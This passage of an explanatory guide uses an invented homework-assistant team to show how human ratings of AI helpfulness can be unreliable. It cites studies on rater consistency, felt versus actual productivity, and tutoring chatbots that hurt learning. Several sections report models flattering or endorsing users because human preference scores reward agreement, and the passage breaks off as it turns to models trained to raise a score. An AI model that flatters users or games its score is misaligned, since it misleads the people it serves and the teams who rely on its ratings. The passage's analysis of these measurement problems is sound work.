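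Changing the *form* of the question made much more difference. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the four models, but a person's ratings and ranking agreed on the favourite in only 68.8 per cent of trials. Some of the mismatches must be near-ties, but these were the same people judging the same conversations in one sitting. Their general wishes looked steadier, as 92 per cent agreed that the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words and nearly half edited the description.

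### How unreliable ratings hide a real relation

Suppose the quality the teachers are trying to mark really is connected with learning, with a true correlation of 0.6. The team can't observe either thing directly. It has one teacher's marks, which have a reliability of 0.5 (the correlation between two equivalent sets of marks), and a short quiz with a reliability of 0.8. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how random error weakens a correlation:

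observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the marks × reliability of the quiz).

If the qualities behind the teacher's marks and the quiz scores correlate at 0.6, and the marks have a reliability of 0.5 and the quiz 0.8, the expected correlation between marks and scores is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38. The marks and scores would then share only 14 per cent of their variance, although the underlying qualities share 36 per cent. If the teacher's reliability were only 0.2, the expected correlation would fall to 0.24, which a team with 50 pupils could hardly distinguish from zero. The team might then discard a good definition because the teacher marked inconsistently.

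Averaging scores from several raters makes them more reliable. The formula for Cronbach's alpha applies to raters as well as to questionnaire items, so if three teachers each have a reliability of 0.5, their average has a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. The observed correlation then rises to 0.6 × √(0.75 × 0.8) = 0.46.

The team can also divide 0.38 by 0.63 to recover 0.6, but this correction works only if the errors are random and unrelated. A teacher who gives extra marks to any reply ending in a question will do so both times she rates it, which raises the measured reliability. If she also marks the quiz by hand, her habits may raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it. Underestimating reliability also makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1. The team should therefore publish the uncorrected figure beside the corrected one.

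### How steady are real raters?

Few public datasets ask the same person about the same thing twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people rated replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it, and gave no guidance on what makes a reply good. Kirk and colleagues accept that a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100.

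Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) were.

Both figures need careful interpretation. The PluriHarms count is based on only seven pairs of requests, and four of them differ in substance. In one pair, the first request is about how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the second is about how to win the trust of 14- to 16-year-olds, and a rater may well think one is worse than the other. On the three pairs that reword the same request, 29.2 per cent of raters gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 16.7 per cent gave scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request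 for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater contradicted herself on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs, but this is probably weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears. The figure seems to come from the much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs used in the paper's appendix. PRISM participants rated up to four models' replies to each opening question, so most of those pairs are probably different replies to the same question, which can deserve different scores.

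The strictest test left 44 cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand into four types.

| Type of response | Cases | Average gap | Example, with the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion but has to answer | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
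| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A non-committal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the task or doesn't look | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

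The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question months apart. One annotator's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are an example. The idea of constructed preferences comes from psychology. In one well-known experiment, people chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Similarly, the same person could find the Kanye West answer balanced one day and evasive the next.

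The types are plausible, but the sorting depends on the researchers' reading of each case. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could hold a real preference about such content, so it isn't surprising that they classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. The inconsistent ratings of the greeting may also have another explanation. PRISM participants saw several replies side by side, and a plain "Hi there!" might look perfect beside three bad replies and dull beside three good ones. More important, the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

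### Does the noise average out?

Developers who collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons can average out random inconsistency. If a single rating is off by 20 points on average, in no particular direction, the average of 100 independent ratings is off by only about 2. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this works for many tasks, especially where one reply is clearly better, and that a person who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference worth recording. But they argue that some of the inconsistency leans in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove that part.

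The researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random selections of that rater's scores. The steadier half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less steady half, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. The researchers then simulated a small project with five raters per request and a majority vote. Keeping only the steadier raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent), and keeping only the less steady ones changed it on 11. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts, but that figure seems to be the two counts added together (28 of 150).

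Even the smaller figures may reflect differences between requests rather than unsteady scoring. The test compares a rater's scores for different requests on one theme, and Li and colleagues designed their requests to run from harmless to dangerous. Someone who scores a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 will look inconsistent, though she may be the more discerning rater. PluriHarms also has unusually many borderline requests, where a small shift is enough to change the verdict. It measures the harmfulness of requests, not the helpfulness of replies.

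Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that existing statistical models that give each rater her own error rate cannot recover an opinion the rater never had. They point out that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which suggests that inattention is not the only cause. They have not tested whether filtering or down-weighting improves a trained model, and they call this an open question.

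*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how averaging can fail if a rater's preferences depend on her state, such as how much distressing material she has read that day. Suppose rested raters prefer Version B 60 per cent of the time and exhausted raters prefer it only 40 per cent of the time. If exhausted raters supply 70 per cent of the judgments, Version B's win rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, so Version A wins. Another million judgments from the same workforce would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong result. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but contains no data, so nobody knows how large such shifts are. Averaging also fails to remove any other bias that raters share. If teachers overmark replies that end in a question by half a point, the average mark for those replies will be half a point too high,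 even with 3,000 teachers.

The objection holds for the greeting but not for the question marks. Random scores for small talk mostly waste money. Before trusting a large average, a developer needs to know whether the errors tend in the same direction, which a count of inconsistent pairs doesn't show.

### Consistent raters who mean different things

Ghafouri and colleagues describe three raters. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third actionable. Suppose they mark the two replies to the bracket problem out of 10.

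| Rater's meaning of "helpful" | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 9 | 5 |
| Supportive | 4 | 8 |
| Actionable | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The raters give the same marks a month later, when the form says "assists the pupil" instead of "helps", and when the replies change places. They pass every consistency check perfectly because each rater carefully applies a settled meaning. But the averages don't measure any of the three qualities, and the winner depends on the mix of raters, as it did with the parents who voted by accuracy or by warmth. Adding a second rater with the first meaning and the same marks would put Version A ahead by 7.0 to 6.3.

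Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that the instrument works the same way for every group that uses it. In a simple model, a rater's mark is a + b × h, where h is the quality of the reply, a is the rater's general leniency and b is how strongly the rater's marks respond to quality. If parents and teachers have the same b but a different a, each group's marks can still be used to measure the gap between two versions, but a parent's 3 isn't equivalent to a teacher's 3. If b also differs, a one-point gap means a different amount of quality in each group. The three raters above don't even share the same h, so adjusting a or b can't make their marks comparable.

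Test publishers look for this problem with differential item functioning analysis. They compare two groups of pupils who do equally well overall and check whether any question is much harder for one group. If one is, it probably measures something besides the intended skill, such as familiarity with a sport. The homework team can treat its replies as the questions and its raters as the pupils. It first picks replies that reasonable people should agree on, such as ones with wrong mathematics, and finds that parents mark these 0.4 points lower than teachers. That is ordinary strictness, so the team adds 0.4 to all the parents' marks. The two groups then agree on hints and on confirmations of correct work, but parents give worked solutions 1.3 points more than teachers do. A gap concentrated in one kind of reply suggests that the groups are not marking the same quality.

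The method needs a fair number of raters in each group, and the team has to guess which groups to compare. If half the parents think like teachers, comparing parents with teachers will blur the difference. The method also doesn't show why the groups differ. To find out, the team can interview raters, asking them to say what they are thinking as they mark a few replies and to put the question in their own words. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 such interviews for important datasets. A parent's comment such as "well, it gave her the answer, so it helped" would explain more about the 1.3 points than collecting more marks.

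### Noise, different meanings and different values

When two raters disagree about a reply, they may be careless, may be answering different questions, or may want different things for the pupil. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can make the problem worse.

If the teacher who gave a 4 would give a 2 next week, the disagreement is noise. The team can collect more marks per reply, let raters answer "unsure", and stop asking about replies that nobody has views on. If raters interpret the question differently, adding more of them only produces a more precise score that still mixes those interpretations, so the team should rewrite its guidelines, add examples and have the replies marked again. If the father and the teacher understand each other and still prefer different replies, they disagree about the definition. The team then has to report the two groups separately,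 let schools choose, or decide openly whose view counts.

To tell the causes apart, the team should first have raters mark the same items twice, because if their own marks are inconsistent, a gap between the groups can't be taken as disagreement. It should then give both groups the same written definition and have them mark again. If the gap closes, the groups had probably meant different things. But it may also close because the parents are applying a rule they dislike, so the team should ask them afterwards which version they would want for their own child. If they still choose Version A, the disagreement is about values.

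Researchers who study disagreement between raters tend to assume it has a single cause. Li and colleagues, for example, treat it as a sign of different perspectives. They found that people who had encountered more abuse online rated requests as more harmful, while more educated people rated them as less harmful. These effects were systematic but small. Raters' traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 per cent in combination, while features of the requests explained 27.3 per cent. Using the same ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits barely predict which raters are inconsistent, so a developer can't screen out inconsistent raters by background.

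*PRISM-X* indirectly tests how much of the disagreement reflects stable personal tastes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one model on everybody's ratings and another that also adapted to each participant's own. Participants rated the personalized model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gap should have been much larger if their tastes differed greatly and their ratings captured this. Tastes in this group may be mostly shared, or one person's few dozen ratings may be too noisy to learn from.

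### Rating as survey work

Survey researchers have dealt with these problems for decades, and some of them now argue that collecting human feedback is survey research. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) observed that few machine-learning researchers have any training in data collection. In slides for a talk, Eckman (2025) recommends recruiting many different kinds of people, paying them adequately, writing instructions at the reading level of a fourteen-year-old, and testing both the instructions and the interface before the work starts. If the homework team recruited pupils as raters, its six pages of guidelines would probably be too hard for them to read.

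In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest? RLHF as Survey Design and Content Moderation*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examine OpenAI's published reports and product documents from 2017 onwards. They argue that training on human feedback is partly a survey, because it gathers and aggregates judgments, and partly content moderation, because it decides which outputs a system may produce. They conclude that current practices fall short as surveys on construct validity, on defining whose views the raters represent, on aggregation and on interpretation, and that they make the moderation rules hard for outsiders to examine.

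Surveys call for descriptive instructions and moderation for prescriptive ones. Developers often combine the two. They tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, filter out those who disagree, and describe the result as human preferences. High agreement may then show only that the raters followed the instructions.

The homework team's teachers are moderators in this sense. Their marks can show how well each version fits the team's definition, and the team should check that the marks are consistent with the rules. The thirty adults in the poll were survey respondents, so the team would have to say which population they represent. Thirty people recruited through the office would not represent parents in general, even if each gave the same answer every time.

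## Checking that a higher score means more help

Three teachers can mark consistently, mean the same thing by "helpful", and still be wrong about which replies help pupils. To check, the homework team needs evidence other than people's opinions of the replies. Several research groups have collected such evidence for other AI systems by separately recording what people thought of the help they got and what it did for them, and the two often differ. As before, the homework figures are invented.

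### Two attributes, each measured in two ways

The team suspects that pupils call the assistant helpful when it merely agrees with them. So it measures both helpfulness and agreeableness, each with a pupil rating and a separate test. Three hundred pupils each use one of the two versions of the assistant for an evening, then rate from 1 to 5 how helpful it was and how far it went along with what they said. To test helpfulness, the team gives them a short quiz on similar problems the next day, which they take without the assistant. To test agreeableness, the team copies each conversation, adds three wrong statements in the pupil's name, such as "so 3(x + 4) is 3x + 4", and counts how many the assistant accepts. The correlations are as follows.

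| | Helpfulness: pupil rating | Agreeableness: pupil rating | Helpfulness: quiz | Agreeableness: planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: pupil rating | – | | | |
| Agreeableness: pupil rating | 0.65 | – | | |
| Helpfulness: quiz | 0.25 | −0.05 | – | |
| Agreeableness: planted errors | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.15 | – |

Two measures of the same attribute should correlate with each other. The two measures of agreeableness do (0.55), so pupils notice when the assistant gives way to them, but the two measures of helpfulness correlate at only 0.25. Measures of different attributes should correlate less than that, yet the pupils' helpfulness rating correlates at 0.45 with the planted-error test, which measures agreeableness by a different method. The rating is therefore a better indicator of whether the assistant gives in than of whether the pupil learned anything.

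The 0.65 correlation between the two ratings is harder to interpret, because a pupil in a good mood may give high ratings for everything. Mood can hardly explain the 0.45 correlation, since the pupil takes no part in the planted-error test. Random error in the quiz doesn't explain the gap either. It does weaken correlations, but correcting for a quiz reliability of, say, 0.6 would only raise 0.25 to 0.25/√0.6 = 0.32.

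The rating is still worth something. If the team puts both measures in standard deviations, the combination that best predicts the quiz is

0.40 × helpfulness rating − 0.33 × planted errors accepted,

which correlates 0.39 with the quiz, against 0.25 for the rating alone. So of two pupils who gave the same rating, the one whose assistant accepted fewer mistakes probably learned more. The team would have to confirm the weights on new pupils, because it chose them to fit these ones. The table also can't show that the assistant caused any of the learning. Keen pupils may both like the assistant more and do better on the quiz.

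### Programmers who felt faster

Programming is a good place to look for a gap between felt and real help, because researchers can time the work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, and the rest had one of seven language models, all now long superseded. People working alone averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 models were 78 seconds faster, those with CodeLlama-34b models 64 and those with GPT-4o 60, while those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b models were 10 seconds slower. Only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant.

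Users worked faster with models that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, but their speed did not rise in proportion to the scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19 per cent higher than that of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8 per cent faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85 per cent higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3 per cent faster, a difference that could have been due to chance.

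Users rated CodeLlama-34b at 3.3 out of 10 for helpfulness, below CodeLlama-7b at 4.2, although the larger model had saved them time and the smaller one hadn't. They also accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions (5 per cent against 9). Judging by their comments, this was probably because its suggestions often ignored the surrounding code and its chat replies took about ten seconds to arrive instead of five. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't track performance, but one reversal is weak evidence for that. GPT-3.5 beat both CodeLlama models on ratings and time, and each model had only 25 to 35 users. How often people kept the code they accepted was a better signal than acceptance. Code accepted from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was more likely to still be there a minute later than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings.

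METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a stronger test. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand they expected AI to shorten the work by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

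The 19 per cent figure also comes from the developers, who reported their time task by task. They could apparently say how long a task took, but they misjudged how long it would have taken otherwise, which nobody can observe. Anyone who rates an assistant as helpful is making the same kind of comparison with something that didn't happen. In a randomised trial, researchers can observe both sides of the comparison, in different tasks or different people.

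The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, for reasons related to the outcome measure. So a developer who says today that AI makes her 20 per cent faster may well be right, or may be underestimating the gain. But developers said the same in early 2025 and were wrong by 39 percentage points, so we can't tell from such an estimate alone whether it is accurate.

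The illusion also appears outside programming. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people in all on tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks. Participants predicted that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. Their predictions were close for unaided work (99 seconds predicted, 93.7 actual) but only about half the actual time for work with the chatbot (43.3 predicted, 86.2 actual). People using the chatbot spent most of their time writing the prompt. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

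A little experience did not correct these expectations. In another of the experiments, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next easy tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone, and they were more inclined to believe that it was faster. Some of the benefit they felt was real, though. The chatbot reduced reported mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the 0.90 points that other people had predicted. If "helpful" includes saving effort, a rating can be partly right about help even when the rater is wrong about time.

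### Help that ends with the session

The most relevant evidence for the homework team is a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a tutor version, built with input from teachers, that gave hints but not the answer. All three groups then took a test without any help.

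KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, then scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Pupils with the tutor solved 127 per cent more than the textbook group but did no better on the test. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

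Practice results would have put the tutor far ahead, the chatbot second and the textbook last. On the test, the textbook matched the tutor and the chatbot came last. Version A resembles the ordinary chatbot and Version B the tutor, so the test results are a good reason to prefer B to A, but they don't justify promising parents that B teaches more than a textbook. The models were from 2023, and a current one might tutor better, but a company would need a similar test to show that.

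The pattern also appears among adults, in a study where the researchers could score performance exactly. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people play the end of a game of Othello with an AI coach and then two similar positions without one. Another 100 people played all three alone. In the first game, players with the coach finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for those playing alone. In the later games the difference shrank to a quarter of a disc, which is indistinguishable from zero.

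Players who did well with the coach tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Players who asked the coach for the next move tended to finish with more discs in the coached game (0.38) and fewer afterwards (−0.22). Explaining their thinking to the coach was correlated with doing better later (0.36). The researchers didn't tell anyone how to use the coach, so perhaps the players who explained their thinking were simply more interested in the game.

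One player lost the coached game badly, with 19 discs, and complained that the coach "tended to just tell me to think" about limiting the opponent's options. In the games alone, the same player averaged 36 discs, tied for the best result in the study. The researchers chose this case because it was extreme, so it shows only that someone who does well alone can rate the coach poorly. Still, a pupil who wanted the answer from Version B at nine in the evening might complain in much the same way.

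### Capable models and the people who use them

A model's test scores can be a misleading measure of the help it gives, even when the tests are sound. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Each person had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

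When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of doing so. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69 per cent of conversations, well below 95 per cent. This was partly because people left out necessary information, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. More help was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. Only 34 per cent of the suggested conditions were right, and people did hardly better than that at picking out the right ones for their final answers.

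Bean and colleagues also checked two cheaper substitutes for a trial. Scores on medical exam questions, matched to the topics of the scenarios, were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. Simulated patients, played by language models, did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones. The models are old, and newer ones probably ask better questions. But a homework team that plans to test with simulated pupils should still expect them to describe their mistakes more clearly than real pupils do.

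### Differences that experts see and raters miss

When researchers can't measure a benefit directly, they sometimes compare ordinary people's ratings with expert judgment. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's therapist. They distinguished three things a reply can do: soothe, offer another way of seeing the situation (reframing), and agree with the writer's account of who is to blame and why (endorsing). The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the plain version, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

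Ninety-four American adults rated a sample of these replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the plain version, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, and the differences were not statistically significant. The raters also had trouble spotting endorsement when asked to look for it. Of 30 instances where two clinically trained annotators both saw it, a majority of the lay raters saw it in 18, or 60 per cent.

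A team that compared these personas on helpfulness ratings would conclude that it doesn't matter which one it ships. The study can't settle whether that would be a mistake. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40), so the expert standard is itself uncertain on this point. Agreeing with someone whom others have treated badly may also be the kind thing to do. Chi and colleagues measured what was in the replies, not how the writers felt a week later, and their raters were judging replies to strangers. The friend and the therapist may help equally, in different ways. The study does establish that equal ratings are no evidence of equal behaviour.

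A second comparison concerns people whose partners or others use technology to harass or watch them. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated how confident they would feel following a chatbot's advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings differed clearly between chatbots, but not significantly between answers that experts had labelled perfect and answers with something wrong. People can tell whether advice is clear and easy to follow, but they need to know the subject to notice a missing step.

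Endorsement is a mild form of flattery, and preference scores may reward it. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, cite research by Sharma and colleagues that traced flattery in language models to human judgments that reward agreement. If people like being agreed with, a preference score will rise with agreement whether or not the reply helps. The friend persona had the highest of the three averages above, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

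A flattering reply can still be helpful, however. Ariel and Laban tested whether flattering replies are the same ones that leave out the help. They call a reply "displaced" if little useful advice remains once a reader ignores every sentence that only comforts or encourages. They wrote scenarios that varied in how complicated the problem was and how much social pressure the user put on the model, and collected answers from eight models. Extra pressure raised the share of flattering replies by 66 percentage points at one level of complexity and 49 at the other, while the share of displaced replies rose by 2.5 points at one level and not at all at the other. Human raters also scored the 80 replies to complicated problems with low pressure. They rated 28 as flattering and 6 as displaced, with only 3 in both groups, so 25 of the 28 flattering replies still gave useful advice. This gives the homework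 team a reason to measure agreeableness separately, as in the table of correlations, and not to mark a reply down merely because it is nice.

### Where ratings do track help

The same benchmark contains some of the best evidence for using preferences to measure helpfulness. Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios, such as one in which someone has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. They scored 4,134 replies from 18 models by hand. In 130 of the scenarios, a fixed obstacle makes the obvious answer wrong, and a reply counts as displaced if it ignores the obstacle or offers only comfort. They compared each model's rate of displaced replies with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Across the 15 models with a rating, the correlation was −0.71, so the models voters preferred tended to give displaced replies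 less often.

That is a strong result for a score built from casual votes, but with 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9. The models also varied widely, from small open models to some of the best commercial ones of their day. Of the seven that Ariel and Laban class as frontier, six failed in less than 1 per cent of these scenarios, which left almost no difference between them for votes to predict. The seventh, GPT-4o, ranked among the Arena's strongest but failed in 17 per cent. Votes can separate good models from poor ones, but it is harder to use them to compare two versions of one homework assistant built on the same model.

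Raising a score that combines several aspects of quality can also bring benefits measured separately from the score. *Beyond Pass@k* combines the readability, style and ease of review of computer code into one score. In a human study, reviewers took 28 per cent less time to check code optimised for that score, and the share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points. Across six families of models, the score also correlated 0.92 with whether the code worked, so it distinguishes between models in much the same way as correctness alone.

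Finally, there is the Othello study, where players' sense of how well they had done correlated 0.41 with the discs they actually won in the games alone. This is a rating of one's own performance, not of the coach, but it is a fair test of how well people can judge a result. The two therefore share 17 per cent of their variation. A more intuitive reading is to take two players at random and ask how often the one who felt more successful really did better. If both quantities are roughly bell-shaped, the answer is

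P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives 63 per cent for r = 0.41, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It gives about 75 per cent for a correlation the size of the Arena result, and 58 per cent for the correlation of 0.25 between the homework pupils' ratings and their quiz scores.

A correlation of about 0.4 is evidence that a rating is related to benefit, but it is far too weak for judging any one person. If a teacher used pupils' own ratings to decide which of two pupils had understood brackets better, she would be wrong for more than a third of pairs. Averaging over several hundred pupils removes the random errors but not a shared bias, like the teachers' fondness for closing questions. If pupils overrate Version A by 0.4 points because a full solution feels like progress, and Version B is actually better by 0.2, Version A will score 0.2 points higher however many pupils the team asks.

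In the Othello study, players' sense of success followed their results about equally well within the coached group and within the group that played alone throughout (0.41 and 0.43). But after the final games, the previously coached players rated their success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale and the others at 2.51, though the two groups had done equally well. Anyone who checked the rating within one group and then used it to compare the groups would have credited the coach with a lasting benefit that it didn't provide. A team that wants to compare two versions therefore has to check whether *differences between versions* in the rating match differences in the outcome. Two versions give it only one such difference, so it will learn more by including some deliberately poor versions, such as one that gives wrong hints politely.

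### Checking the outcome measure

These checks treat the quiz, the stopwatch or the doctors' answer as the truth, but each can fail in the same ways as a rating. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a sound trial with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question". Choosing an outcome is harder with AI because AI can change the task. Becker and colleagues point out that earlier experiments counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and that both can go up when AI writes longer code or when developers split the same job into smaller parts. So they had developers define each task before the coin flip, then measured how long it took.

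By early 2026, time had become a poor measure too. METR found that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers in its second experiment were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were missing. A growing number of developers also declined to take part. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a bad proxy for the real effect. People had changed how they worked, so "time on a task" no longer measured the same thing.

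Even within one study, whether a model appears to help can also depend on which outcome is measured. In RealHumanEval, some models cut the time people spent per task, but no model significantly raised the number of tasks they finished in 35 minutes. The researchers suspect that the session was too short for the time saved to add up to another finished task.

The homework team's quiz needs checking as much as the teachers' marks do. Its scores should agree with other evidence of the same ability, such as the ordinary class test a month later, and shouldn't mostly reflect how fast a pupil reads. If Version B leads by 6 points on the next day's quiz and by 1 point on the class test, the quiz has largely measured what pupils remember from the evening before.

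The comparison is also weaker if pupils don't use the version they were assigned. Suppose Version B raises quiz scores by 0.2 standard deviations over Version A when pupils use it, but 30 per cent of its pupils get impatient and have another chatbot solve their homework. If those pupils learn no more than they would have with Version A, the trial will show a difference of only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. By the rule of thumb n = 16/d², the team needs about 816 pupils in each group instead of 400. A team that ignored this could easily conclude that hints don't work, when the trial had shown that many pupils won't use them. For a school deciding what to buy, the smaller figure may be more useful, since its pupils could also turn to other chatbots.

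The guidelines also propose a form for reporting such results that requires a team to name the people, the comparison and the period. With 400 pupils in each group, the homework team's claim might read: "Among ninth-graders at four schools, using Version B instead of Version A for six weeks raised scores on an unaided algebra test by 0.15 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.29)." This is much narrower than "Version B is more helpful", but a head teacher could ask sensible questions about every part of it.

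### Decisions a rating can settle

Trials are slow, and most decisions about an assistant are small. For many of these decisions a rating is enough, provided that the claim is about what people felt. If the team wants to know whether pupils find the hints patronising, or will open the app again tomorrow, the pupils' opinion is close to what the team wants to measure. The RealHumanEval programmers who disliked CodeLlama-34b's slow replies gave its makers true and useful information, even though the delay had not slowed their work overall.

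Ratings are also good enough for finding large faults. The Arena result suggests that voters reliably notice when a model is much worse, so a sudden drop in pupils' ratings after an update is a reason to withdraw the update before investigating. Ratings can also shorten a long list of options. With ten drafts of the hint wording, the team could use pupils' ratings to choose three for a proper trial. It would be wise to include one low-rated draft as well. If pupils learn as much from that draft as from the favourites, the ratings are no use for this choice, and the team could not have found this out by testing only the favourites.

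Ratings are least trustworthy when one version does more of the work for the user, as Version A does, because the user feels the benefit at once but notices the harm later, on a test or the next time the assistant isn't there. Ratings are also weak when the versions differ in how much they agree with people, or when users can't spot a fault without the knowledge they came to the assistant to get. Testing a claim that the assistant saves time requires timing people who use it and a comparison group, because both the developers and the people doing simple sums were sure of time savings that mostly didn't exist.

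Both the teachers' marks and the Turkish experiment support the homework team choosing Version B. If the team had only pupils' ratings, and these favoured Version A by a few tenths of a point, that would not be enough evidence to release Version A. How easily a school can reverse a mistake also matters, because it can switch back from a disappointing greeting in an afternoon but can't recover a term in which a class didn't learn to expand brackets.

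## What happens to the score when a model is trained to raise it

The homework team has fair evidence that the more helpful of two finished versions gets higher marks. It now wants to train Version B to earn higher marks. Training needs many thousands of marks, so an LLM judge will apply the teachers' formula. The earlier evidence may not carry over, because a correlation between marks and learning describes the replies the team examined, and training changes which replies the assistant gives. The homework figures are again invented.

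### A well-validated score that picks the worst answer

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a model that can give only three answers to a question. The question might come from a pupil doing homework.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint that fits her mistake | 49 per cent | 0.9 | 0.62 |
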